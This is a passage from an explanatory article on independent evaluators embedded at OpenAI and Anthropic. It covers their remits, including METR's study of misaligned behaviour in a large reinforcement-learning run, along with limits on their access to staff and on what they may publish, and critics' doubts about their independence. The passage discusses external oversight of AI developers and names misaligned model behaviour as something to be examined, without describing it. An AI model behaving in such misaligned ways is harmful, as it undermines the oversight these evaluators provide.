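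| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators can examine material that outsiders rarely see, including unfinished models and training records. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that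 evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rule on conversations is probably the most damaging limit. An employee who knows about a hidden problem is unlikely to describe it to an evaluator who must then tell the company. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right has some value because repeated refusals would be a warning.

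Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank regulators choose their own examiners and can send them to a bank that doesn't want them, whereas Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties and that the scheme is voluntary.
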